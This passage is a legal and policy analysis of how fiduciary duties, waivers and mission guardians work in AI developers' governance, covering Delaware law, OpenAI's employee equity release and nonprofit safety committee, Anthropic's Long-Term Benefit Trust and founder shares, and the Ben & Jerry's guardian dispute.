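Few disagreements inside a company reach a judge, and an executive deciding whether to tell the board about a failed safety test is probably not thinking about a lawsuit. If she believes her job requires loyalty, she will tell them. If her contract lists eleven things she must disclose and the test isn't one of them, she may persuade herself that silence is fine. Leslie worries that calling fiduciary duties "default rules" could strip them of their moral content, and Cardozo feared small exceptions for much the same reason.

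Contractarians can reply that people also behave well to protect their reputations. *Opting Out of Court* (Kastiel and Nili, 2025) examines private equity, where investors commit billions of dollars for years at a time and managers often face conflicts of interest. Investors almost never sue the managers, and the industry relies largely on reputation and informal norms. The paper contrasts this with public markets, where shareholder lawsuits help deter misconduct and shape what companies regard as acceptable.

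Private equity favors reputation as a check on managers, because they have to go back to the same investors for their next fund. Someone who expects to deal with a company only once has much less influence over it. Manesh's study cannot show whether a legal duty improves conduct in such cases, because he counted contract terms and did not measure how managers behaved.

### The release OpenAI asked its employees to sign

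OpenAI's employees held their equity through Aestas, LLC, a Delaware company. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) warns members on the first page that they may never earn anything, but a condition on page 51 mattered more to people who were leaving.

Under section 7.5(c), a departing member had 60 days to sign a general release, giving up all claims against Aestas and its other members over anything that happened before she left. If she didn't sign, Aestas would cancel all her units and she would have to return any payments she was no longer entitled to. The release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, but it did not have to cover certain rights, including legal indemnity and claims about later events.

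An employee who received 1,000 units and left after exactly two years would have earned 500 of them, because under the standard schedule a quarter vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. She would lose the other 500 on leaving. Without the release, she would also lose the 500 she had earned.

On the signature page, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed for both the manager, OpenAI GP, LLC, and the members. He signed for the members because OpenAI GP was their attorney-in-fact, with authority to sign on their behalf.

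The condition became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign exit papers that combined a release with a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI as a researcher, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that included the Aestas terms and Altman's signature.

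Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their promises not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove such promises from its standard exit papers.

A contractarian could defend part of the original arrangement. OpenAI was recruiting highly skilled people who had other job offers, and companies often ask for a release when someone leaves. Usually the employee gets something new in return, such as severance pay, but a departing OpenAI employee was signing to keep what she had already earned. When she joined, she could hardly have known what she might later want to say about the company's safety work, or what form of release the company would accept. The clause mentioned only claims, and the exit papers added the promise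 of silence.

The case therefore supports the critics' doubts about long agreements and about what people can foresee. It also partly supports the contractarians' argument about reputation, since OpenAI changed course under public pressure without a court ruling. But that pressure came only after reporters obtained the documents, thirteen months after the date of the agreement.

The case is weaker evidence on whether anyone can waive a duty of loyalty. An employee who signed the release could no longer sue over earlier conduct, but her signature did not free Aestas's managers from any duty they owed the remaining members.

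## What the law lets companies change or waive

Delaware lets the parties to an LLC or limited partnership agreement remove nearly all fiduciary duties, as contractarians recommend, but it doesn't let a corporation's founders remove the duty of loyalty. A charity's directors have the least freedom, because nobody can release them from the charity's purpose. The legal form that founders choose for an AI developer therefore limits how much legal protection they can later ask investors to give up.

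### LLCs and limited partnerships

Delaware's policy on LLCs is to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" (*6 DE Code § 18-1101*, 2019). An LLC agreement can provide that a manager's duties, including fiduciary duties, are "expanded or restricted or eliminated". The limited partnership statute, as reproduced in the legal database Casemine, has the same wording.

If the developer of the hospital model is an LLC, its founders could expand the managers' duties by requiring them to put safety ahead of profit, or restrict those duties by stating that a delay for safety breaches no duty to investors. If the founders eliminated the duties, investors could challenge a manager's sale of overpriced chips to the company only if it broke a term of the contract. The managers would still owe the hospitals whatever other laws require, because the section covers only duties to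 the company, its members and others bound by the agreement.

Since a 2013 amendment, Delaware's LLC statute has applied the rules "relating to fiduciary duties" wherever the statute itself is silent (Delaware Code, *Cases not provided for in this chapter*, 2026). The amendment rejected Myron Steele's argument that LLC managers should owe no fiduciary duties by default. Courts take the fiduciary rules from corporate law, as the law firm Weil explains in *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in LLC Operating Agreement*, so a manager whose agreement doesn't mention duties owes duties of loyalty and care much like a director's.

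Founders who want to remove fiduciary duties must make that intention "plain and unambiguous". The Delaware firm Morris James takes this standard from a 2021 case, In re Cadira, in *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*. The agreement in that case declared an intent "to restrict" the managers' liability and fiduciary duties as far as the law permitted. That wording is awkward because the statute distinguishes restricting a duty from eliminating it, yet the greatest restriction it permits is elimination. Even a clear waiver can fail if another clause contradicts it. Weil describes a decision suggesting that loose wording in a clause meant to protect managers from liability can restore duties the agreement had removed.

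Under section 18-1101(e), an LLC agreement can instead exculpate managers, so that they owe no damages even for disloyalty.

The implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing survives these changes and waivers. It is a promise that the law reads into every contract, and it prevents one party from exploiting a gap in the terms to take away what the other was plainly supposed to receive. A judge asks what the parties would have agreed to when they signed if they had thought of the problem. This resembles the contractarians' hypothetical bargain, but the judge starts from the terms the parties wrote and adds only what those terms need to work. The covenant doesn't require a manager to put investors' interests ahead of her own.

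The partnership agreement in Dieckman v. Regency (2017) removed the general partner's fiduciary duties and allowed a merger despite a conflict of interest if independent investors or a committee of independent directors approved it. An investor alleged that the general partner had won the vote with a misleading statement and had put someone with a conflict on the committee. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because investors who agreed to be bound by such approvals would have assumed that the general partner would not mislead them.

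The covenant would help investors in an AI developer in much the same limited way. An agreement might waive all fiduciary duties and let managers delay a model on the written advice of a safety committee. Investors would probably have a claim if managers who were merely behind schedule invented the advice, but they would have none if the managers honestly followed advice that turned out to be wrong. They would probably also have none if the managers rushed out the hospital model to earn bonuses, unless the rush undermined some protection in the agreement.

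### What a corporation's charter can change

A Delaware corporation's charter can protect directors from having to pay damages for carelessness. The legislature allowed this after *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, when companies feared they could no longer buy liability insurance for their directors, as the Delaware Supreme Court recalled in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). The provision, section 102(b)(7), does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. Since 2022, the law has also let charters protect senior officers, but only from claims stockholders bring for their own injuries. If a chief executive carelessly released the hospital model and the company lost $500 million, the company, or a stockholder acting on its behalf, could still sue her.

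Directors have another protection that needs no charter term. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, board committees or carefully chosen experts. If the safety staff wrongly reported that the hospital model was safe, directors who reasonably believed them would be protected. Directors couldn't rely on the finance team on that question, because the protection covers only matters that directors reasonably believe are within the adviser's competence. This gives boards a reason to ask their safety staff for a written opinion.

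Section 122(17) comes closest to an advance waiver of the duty of loyalty. It lets a corporation give up its claim to specified business opportunities, or kinds of opportunity, before they arise. If the AI developer had given up its claim to opportunities to buy data centers, its chief executive could have bought the cheap one for herself. Venture capital firms often ask for this term because their partners sit on the boards of several startups and don't want to offer every deal to each of them. The corporation has to specify what it is giving up, so a clause that let the chief executive take anything she liked would probably fail.

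Founders have far more freedom over who makes decisions. Under section 141, a charter can transfer the board's powers to other people, let one class of stock elect particular directors, or give some directors more votes than others. OpenAI and Anthropic use this freedom to give a nonprofit or a trust the power to fill board seats. How directors are chosen doesn't change the duties they owe.

### Approving a conflict of interest

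Corporations can also approve conflicted deals one at a time, and the legislature made this easier in March 2025. Suppose a director wants to sell the company chips from a business she owns. Under section 144, she and the other directors are safe from a fiduciary claim based on her conflict if any of the following is true:

- Most of the disinterested directors on the board or a committee approve the sale in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts.
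- Most of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders favor it, and those voters are informed and free from coercion.
- The sale is fair to the company and its stockholders.

Similar rules apply when the seller is a controlling stockholder, but the committee must have at least two members and the power to reject the deal. If stockholders approve the deal instead, it must have been conditional on their vote from the time it was submitted to them. A controller who wants to buy out all the other stockholders needs both the committee's approval and the stockholder vote, unless the deal is fair.

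The previous rule was stricter. In a 2024 case involving Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controller who stood on both sides of a deal needed both approvals for the business judgment rule to apply. With only one, courts would review the deal for "entire fairness", which covers both the price and how the parties reached it. Lawsuits under that standard were hard to dismiss early, so controllers had a strong reason to obtain both approvals or settle.

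On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected two challenges to the new law in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, alleged that the company had overpaid its majority owner for an asset connected to a wind project in Idaho. A committee of directors approved a price of $107 million, but the price was $117 million when the deal closed, and the minority stockholders never voted on it. Rutledge argued that the legislature could not take remedies away from the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears fiduciary cases, or apply the new rules to deals already made. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Clearway had paid a fair price.

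Section 144 meets some of Tamar Frankel's conditions for valid consent. The company has to disclose the particular deal, and someone without a stake in it has to agree. Frankel would also have a judge ask whether the deal was fair, but under Section 144 the judge no longer asks that once a committee has properly approved it. Much then depends on whether the committee is independent. At a listed company, the law presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found her independent under the stock exchange's rules. A plaintiff needs substantial, specific facts to overcome that presumption, and showing that a controller nominated her is not enough.

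These rules matter because most large AI developers have controllers. The definition includes anyone who can choose a majority of the board, so the OpenAI Foundation would presumably qualify. Anthropic's co-founders probably qualify too, through their special voting share. OpenAI's deals with a controller may face a further check. Section 144 does not stop people from seeking a court order against a deal that violates the charter or an agreement with a government authority, and OpenAI has such an agreement with California's attorney general.

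Section 144 largely doesn't address the conflict that most worries safety researchers, because it defines a conflict as a benefit that other stockholders don't share. If the founders release the hospital model early and the share price rises, every stockholder gains in proportion, so the founders have no conflict under this definition even if they gain billions of dollars. A bonus that depends on the launch date can be a conflict because the other stockholders don't receive it.

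### Promises not to sue

Investors in a corporation can sometimes waive by contract rights that its charter could not take from them. Travis Laster, who had criticized broad waivers in LLC agreements, considered such a contract as a judge in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich* (2023). Several venture capital funds had put almost $39 million into Fugue, a cloud security startup. By early 2021 it had failed to find a buyer and needed cash. George Rich led a group that invested about $8 million. He first required the funds to promise that they would support any later sale that met eight criteria, and that they would not sue him or his associates over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

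A potential buyer contacted Fugue that June. In July its two independent directors resigned, and the three remaining directors, including Rich, approved the sale of nearly four million more preferred shares at the April price. Rich bought some of the shares. Fugue then sold itself for $120 million, and the funds sued despite promising not to.

Laster held that the funds' promise not to sue was valid in principle. In his view, a fiduciary relationship cannot exist without the duty of loyalty, but a beneficiary can authorize a specific act that would otherwise be a breach. Trust and agency law have long allowed this. The funds' promise covered one kind of sale and left the other stockholders' rights intact.

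Laster assessed whether such a promise is reasonable using six factors from an earlier Delaware Supreme Court decision: whether there is a written contract, how clear the waiver is, whether the stockholder understood it, whether she could have refused, whether she got something in return, and how sophisticated she is. The funds were experienced investors with the power to block Rich's investment, so the case for holding them to their promise was unusually strong.

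Even so, Laster let their lawsuit continue. A promise not to sue cannot protect people who cause harm intentionally, and the alleged facts supported an inference that the directors had acted in bad faith. He added that a general waiver of fiduciary claims would be "a non-starter" and that even a narrow one would probably be unreasonable if it applied to ordinary retail investors.

An AI developer could use this decision to protect safety delays. Its venture investors might promise not to sue over any delay of up to six months that a safety committee recommended in writing. That promise would be about as specific as the one at Fugue, and the investors could still sue over self-dealing. But it would bind only the investors who signed it, and after a public offering like Anthropic's, the company would have many stockholders who hadn't.

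### Texas and Nevada

xAI's parent, SpaceX, left Delaware for Texas in 2024, and xAI itself began in Nevada. Nevada directors and officers generally owe damages only for breaches involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, and they don't need a charter term to get this protection. Texas adopted a similar approach for listed companies in 2025. A shareholder there has to overcome a presumption that the directors acted properly, and then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Both states therefore go further than Delaware in limiting liability for disloyalty. Bell, Kristy and colleagues, in *Open for Business*, connect Delaware's own changes to concern about "DExit", the departure of companies for such states.

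### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation follows the same rules on exculpation, business opportunities and conflicted deals as any other Delaware corporation. The form adds the duty to balance, which is easy to meet. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director satisfies her fiduciary duties in balancing if her decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition means that at least some sensible person could have made the same choice.

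Owning stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a decision about the balance. A founder with $5 billion in shares could vote for the early launch and still count as disinterested, as long as her holding wouldn't create a conflict in an ordinary corporation.

Founders can use the charter to make the balancing duty stricter. By default, if a director without a conflict fails to balance the three interests, the failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of exculpation. If the charter also exculpates directors for carelessness, she will owe no damages. But section 365(c) lets the charter provide that the failure could count as disloyalty, which no charter can exculpate, and the director might then have to pay damages. Before 2020, directors were protected from a finding of disloyalty or bad faith for this failure only if the charter said so.

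A charter could therefore make directors personally liable for ignoring the public benefit, although founders might struggle to recruit people on those terms. It would be easier to strengthen the reporting rules. The statute requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses and how well it has done. The charter or bylaws can also require the company to report more often, publish its reports and obtain outside certification. An AI developer could use such provisions to commit itself to publishing an independent assessment of its safety work every year.

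The law is less clear on whether a charter can rank the mission above profit in every decision. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's charter should state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission. The campaign cited section 102(b)(1), which allows almost any provision on the powers of directors and stockholders that is not contrary to Delaware law. But section 365(a) requires the board to balance all three interests. A charter could probably give safety great weight, or priority in particular decisions, as OpenAI's now does. A charter that required directors to ignore stockholders altogether would be more vulnerable to challenge.

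Not For Private Gain also explained why control over board seats is no substitute for changing the duty. If the nonprofit fires directors for putting profit first, their replacements will have the same duty to balance and might conclude that it requires the same decision.

A PBC can also drop these duties fairly easily. Since 2020, it has been able to become an ordinary corporation by amending its charter, which normally requires approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the voting stock. Founders who want the commitment to last have to write a higher threshold into the charter or give someone a veto over the change.

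### Charities

Waiving a fiduciary duty requires the consent of the person owed it. For example, an adult beneficiary of a family trust can consent to a particular conflict of interest the trustee has. But a charity's directors owe their duties to the charity and its purposes, and a purpose can't consent. If the directors voted to release themselves, they would be both giving and receiving the permission.

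Directors can change a charity's purpose if they follow its bylaws and state law, which usually means notifying a regulator. Even then, the assets the charity already owns stay committed to charitable purposes, as Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. They cite Delaware cases holding that a charity must use its general assets for the purposes it was organized to serve. If a charity raised $1 billion for safe AI and then amended its purpose to support museums, it could raise new money for museums but might well have to keep spending the $1 billion on safe AI.

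If the charity dissolves, federal tax law requires whatever is left after debts to go to another charity or to a government for public purposes. Delaware law also bars a nonprofit corporation from merging into a public benefit corporation, because such a merger would be a quick way to turn charitable assets into investors' property.

The directors can still sell assets for their fair market value, because the charity then has the money instead. A controlling stake in an AI developer is harder to replace than an office building, because it includes the power to stop an unsafe release. Once the charity has sold that power, it may not be able to buy anything similar with the proceeds.

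### OpenAI's agreements from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI combined a charity with for-profit entities formed under the flexible law of partnerships and LLCs. The nonprofit owned and controlled OpenAI GP, the general partner of the for-profit partnership created in 2019. OpenAI GP later also managed the LLC in which Microsoft invested. The nonprofit's directors could not waive their duty to its purpose, so OpenAI asked its investors to accept that purpose.

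Aprill and colleagues quote a notice, set in large purple boxes, that opened the partnership documents. It ranked the mission above profit and let the general partner put all the cash into research without owing the investors anything for doing so. The notice on the 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC is nearly identical, except that the duty to the mission belongs to "the Company" instead of the general partner. The earlier wording is more useful to someone who wants to hold managers to the mission, because it names the party that makes the decisions.

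These notices expanded the duties by adding the mission and restricted them by removing any obligation to seek profit. Their wording did not eliminate the duty of loyalty. Under the "plain and unambiguous" standard, an investor could still have objected if OpenAI's managers had bought overpriced chips from themselves, because that would have served neither the mission nor the investors.

Both notices cite section 6.4 of the agreement for details. OpenAI had not made the operating agreement of its main LLC public when Not For Private Gain wrote in May 2025, and the notices alone don't show whether section 6.4 also waived the managers' ordinary duties to investors. If it did, investors had given up their protection against self-dealing as well as their claim to maximum profit.

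The LLC's agreement also said it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would have after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of work. This warned investors about risk but didn't make the investment a gift. Unlike donors to the nonprofit, investors in the for-profit had a claim on profits up to a cap, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for its first backers. If one of them put in $10 million, they could receive up to $1 billion before any further returns went to the nonprofit.

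The mission clause also had a tax purpose. Aprill and colleagues found that OpenAI's tax filings described the partnership agreement as giving the charitable purposes priority over maximizing profits for the other participants. They compared this to a 2004 tax ruling on a university that kept control of the curriculum in a joint business with a private company. OpenAI didn't have to follow that ruling, but similar terms helped protect the nonprofit's tax exemption.

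Other terms gave the managers powers that were not necessarily related to safety. Under section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement, the manager decided who could take part when OpenAI organized a sale of employees' equity, and at what price. A former researcher excluded for criticizing the company's safety record could argue that the manager had misused its power, if it still owed her a duty of loyalty. If section 6.4 had waived that duty, she would have to rely on the implied covenant, and the manager's broad discretion would make her case difficult.

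Until OpenAI became a PBC in 2025, it could set its managers' duties almost entirely by contract. The table gives the main Delaware rules for each legal form.

| Duty | LLC or limited partnership | Ordinary corporation | PBC | Charity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | The agreement can eliminate it | The charter cannot eliminate it but can give up specified opportunities; disinterested directors or stockholders can approve particular deals | Same as an ordinary corporation | The directors cannot waive it |
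| Care | The agreement can eliminate it | The charter can remove damages but not the duty | Same as an ordinary corporation | The charter can remove damages but not the duty |
| Good faith | The agreement can eliminate the fiduciary duty but not the implied covenant | The charter cannot remove liability for bad faith | Same, but a disinterested failure to balance is not bad faith unless the charter makes it so | The charter cannot remove liability for bad faith |
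| Duty to a mission or public benefit | None unless the agreement creates one; the parties can later remove it | None beyond the purpose in the charter, which the board and stockholders can amend | The directors must balance it with other interests; the charter can make the duty stricter | The directors cannot waive it; if they change the purpose, existing assets stay charitable |

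## The view that managers should owe their duty to a mission

Delaware law lets the founders of an AI developer loosen managers' duties to investors. It also lets them add a mission duty, a duty to advance a stated purpose such as benefit to humanity, and rank it beside or above the duties to investors. People who favor a mission duty usually also want to give the final say on safety to mission guardians. These are directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic both have mission guardians, but with very different powers.

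### The case for guardians without a stake

Suppose that delaying the hospital model by three months would lower the company's value by $2 billion. A founder with 3.2% of the stock would lose $64 million. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders kept about that percentage of its publicly traded class after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The harm to the hospitals would cost the founder money only if it led to lawsuits or lost customers. Even an honest founder might therefore prefer the more reassuring interpretation of the safety tests, yet Delaware law would not treat her stake as a conflict of interest.

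A trustee who owns no stock would lose no money by waiting. But if the law required her to weigh the stockholders' $2 billion against the danger to the hospitals, she might still feel obliged to launch. If the law put the mission first but left the founder in charge, the founder would decide what the mission required. Supporters of mission duties therefore want both a law that puts the mission first and a trustee without stock in charge.

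Anthropic gives a similar reason for its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It expected some of its decisions to have consequences far beyond the company, and it wanted the directors making those decisions to have the right incentives.

The argument has a gap, because a trustee with no stake in a delay also has no stake in a launch. If she holds back a model that would have helped to discover a drug, the patients who needed it will never know, while the public will hear about a release that leads to an attack on a hospital. Supporters have to assume that she cares enough about the mission to weigh the harm to both groups of patients fairly.

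### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit keeps its power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds its special Class N shares. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up those shares.

On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On other matters, they follow the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation.

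The directors would therefore not weigh the stockholders' $2 billion when deciding on the hospital model. Money could still matter indirectly. A director might argue that the company needs the revenue for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Both are arguments about the mission, so the rule seems to permit them.

The agreement does not define "safety or security issue." The hospital model's release date is clearly one, since tests found a dangerous flaw. It is less clear whether the rule covers a decision to move computing power from safety research to a new product, or to cut the price of a model that some customers already misuse. Executives who want profit to count have a reason to call such decisions commercial.

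The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also intervene directly. Under the agreement, the nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the SSC an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the risk falls within the company's own thresholds. If those thresholds tolerated safeguards that fail one time in twenty, the SSC could still hold back the hospital model without dismissing the chief executive or replacing any directors.

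OpenAI also made several promises to the California Attorney General about directors' duties and conflicts of interest:

- The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.
- SSC members, like the company's directors, must consider only the mission on safety and security issues.
- The SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair when the restructuring took effect.
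- Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more of the nonprofit's existing directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Directors who serve on both boards take yearly training on the duties they owe to each.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, with no job in the company and no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets this test.
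- Only independent directors may sit on the company's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, its governance guidelines or the rights attached to the Class N stock, and to sell its main assets.

These terms reduce the conflicts without removing them. Someone who serves on both boards may have to ignore stockholders' returns when discussing a model's safety but consider them when discussing its price. The SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but its other members can. The company's own chief compliance officer helps provide the training for the nonprofit's directors, who oversee the company. The agreement calls for robust policies on conflicts of interest but does not expressly forbid the nonprofit's directors from owning the company's stock.

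### Anthropic's trust and its special shares

Anthropic places its mission beside investors' interests. In its October 2026 registration statement, the company describes its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". A director deciding on the hospital model would have to weigh that purpose, the $2 billion and the danger to the hospitals, but she could still choose the delay.

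The LTBT is a purpose trust, which is a trust set up to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. Morley and colleagues described an arrangement in which five trustees would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain major decisions. The trust now elects a majority of a seven-member board.

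NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can only elect and remove directors, who can dismiss him. The trustees also cannot delay a release themselves. If they learned about the flaw in the hospital model two weeks before launch, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and then hope that a majority of the board voted to wait.

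For its public offering, Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
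| F | An LLC owned by the co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of general votes, including votes on the directors the trust does not elect | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | None |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct it alone. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a majority of the founders normally decides, but some decisions need more support. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders. The share's voting weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock, so the founders keep 50.1% of the vote however small their financial stake becomes.

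The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express puts each founder's holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. If all seven voted the same way, they would control about 61% of general votes.

Anthropic defended this arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It warned investors that the arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It also told them that the trust and the founders might have different interests from other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. An investor who buys Class A stock after those warnings is much like the informed investor in the contractarian argument.

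The offering also changed how Anthropic fills its board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the earlier arrangement. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Preferred stockholders, mostly investors from earlier funding rounds, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four. The founders' votes now decide all three seats that the trust does not fill, so the investors no longer have a seat of their own.

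The founders probably also have a say in the choice of the trust's fourth director, whose appointment needs a board committee's consent. If that seat became vacant and the committee rejected every candidate, only three of the six remaining directors would be the trust's.

A similar split had already occurred under the old rules. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. According to loops, the board then had three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, the trust lacked the working majority that its share was supposed to give it.

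The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may have one. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares through stock awards, worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83. Financial Express also reports that a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering, though he could not keep any profit from it. The same article mentions a proposed $3 million purchase by Chris Liddell. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Liddell is one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. These sums are small compared with the founders' holdings of roughly $20 billion each, but people with stock in the company still make the decisions about safety.

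### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that, as of May 2026, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They call this power a "kill switch".

Anthropic had not published the terms of that power. As loops noted in early October, the charter let the trust's special stock become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any power to abolish the trust without its consent therefore had to come from the unpublished trust agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders opposed.

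The power to overrule the trust remains in the October filing, but different people appear to hold it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees presumably take part through their Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters.

The founders gained the most between May and October. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the Class F share gave Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time. Outside investors lost their board seat and probably much of their power over the trust. If a vote to end the trust counts general stockholder votes, they cannot win it without the founders, who hold 50.1% of those votes. The founders' voting majority and the trust's board majority remained after Anthropic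 amended the filing on November 10, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and both appear in the final prospectus.

In May, the kill switch protected investors from the trust. In its new form, it lets the people who run the company overrule the body that is supposed to oversee them, if enough employees agree. Employees might well refuse to help founders abandon the mission, but many also own stock, so they too would gain from a profitable release.

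If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the founders' power ends and Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A stockholders would then elect the directors the trust does not choose. The Standard reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

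The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission guardians | The nonprofit's directors, including the members of the SSC | The trustees of the LTBT |
| Who chooses the guardians | The nonprofit's board | The existing trustees, for one-year terms |
| Who appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven but needs a committee's consent for one; the founders' votes decide the other three |
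| What directors may weigh on safety | Only the mission | Stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected, and the public benefit |
| Guardians' power over a release | The SSC can halt it | The trustees can only replace directors |
| Who can remove or overrule the guardians | Investors cannot; the nonprofit's board controls its own membership | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

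### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little. Guardians gain nothing personally by pursuing the mission, and they face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own stock. Fried and Reiter accept this but think guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot remove guardians, and guardians lose no money when a decision goes wrong, so they may damage both the company and the mission.

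Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed that a group of independent directors would protect the brand and its "social mission". These directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever on both. For about twenty years, they and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered those sales inconsistent with the social mission. Consumers who opposed the decision boycotted the brand, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Several American states, including Florida, Texas and New York, sold pension fund investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune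 (2026). Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, which Fried and Reiter say was far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

The directors also failed to achieve their own goal. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so sales that might have ended with the license could continue. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business, and the directors could no longer impose costs on Unilever.

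Fried told Fortune that he had thought this "an ill-considered arrangement" that nobody would ever copy. He and Reiter think that OpenAI copied it, and that OpenAI's board also set back its own cause in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him.

Fried and Reiter see little improvement in OpenAI's restructuring. The nonprofit still appoints every director, can veto major transactions, and can block the company's actions on safety through the SSC. The company's fiduciary duties do not restrain the guardians either, because directors must ignore investors on safety and may put the mission ahead of profit on other matters. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design, in which trustees have a reason to avoid extreme decisions because stockholders can remove them.

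Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and the third is Anthropic. It is also unclear how much of Unilever's lost value resulted from the ice cream dispute, since Unilever made an unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business during the same period. And Ben & Jerry's was a small part of a very large group, so its directors could damage businesses they had no responsibility for. The guardians of an AI developer oversee the whole company, so most of the damage they caused would fall on the company they are responsible for.

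A defender of OpenAI's current design can also point to the SSC, which can delay one model for three months without dismissing anyone. A board whose main power is to dismiss the chief executive has to choose between doing almost nothing and causing a crisis. Fried and Reiter count the SSC's veto as one more way for guardians to hurt investors, but the veto might make more destructive decisions, such as dismissing the chief executive, less likely.

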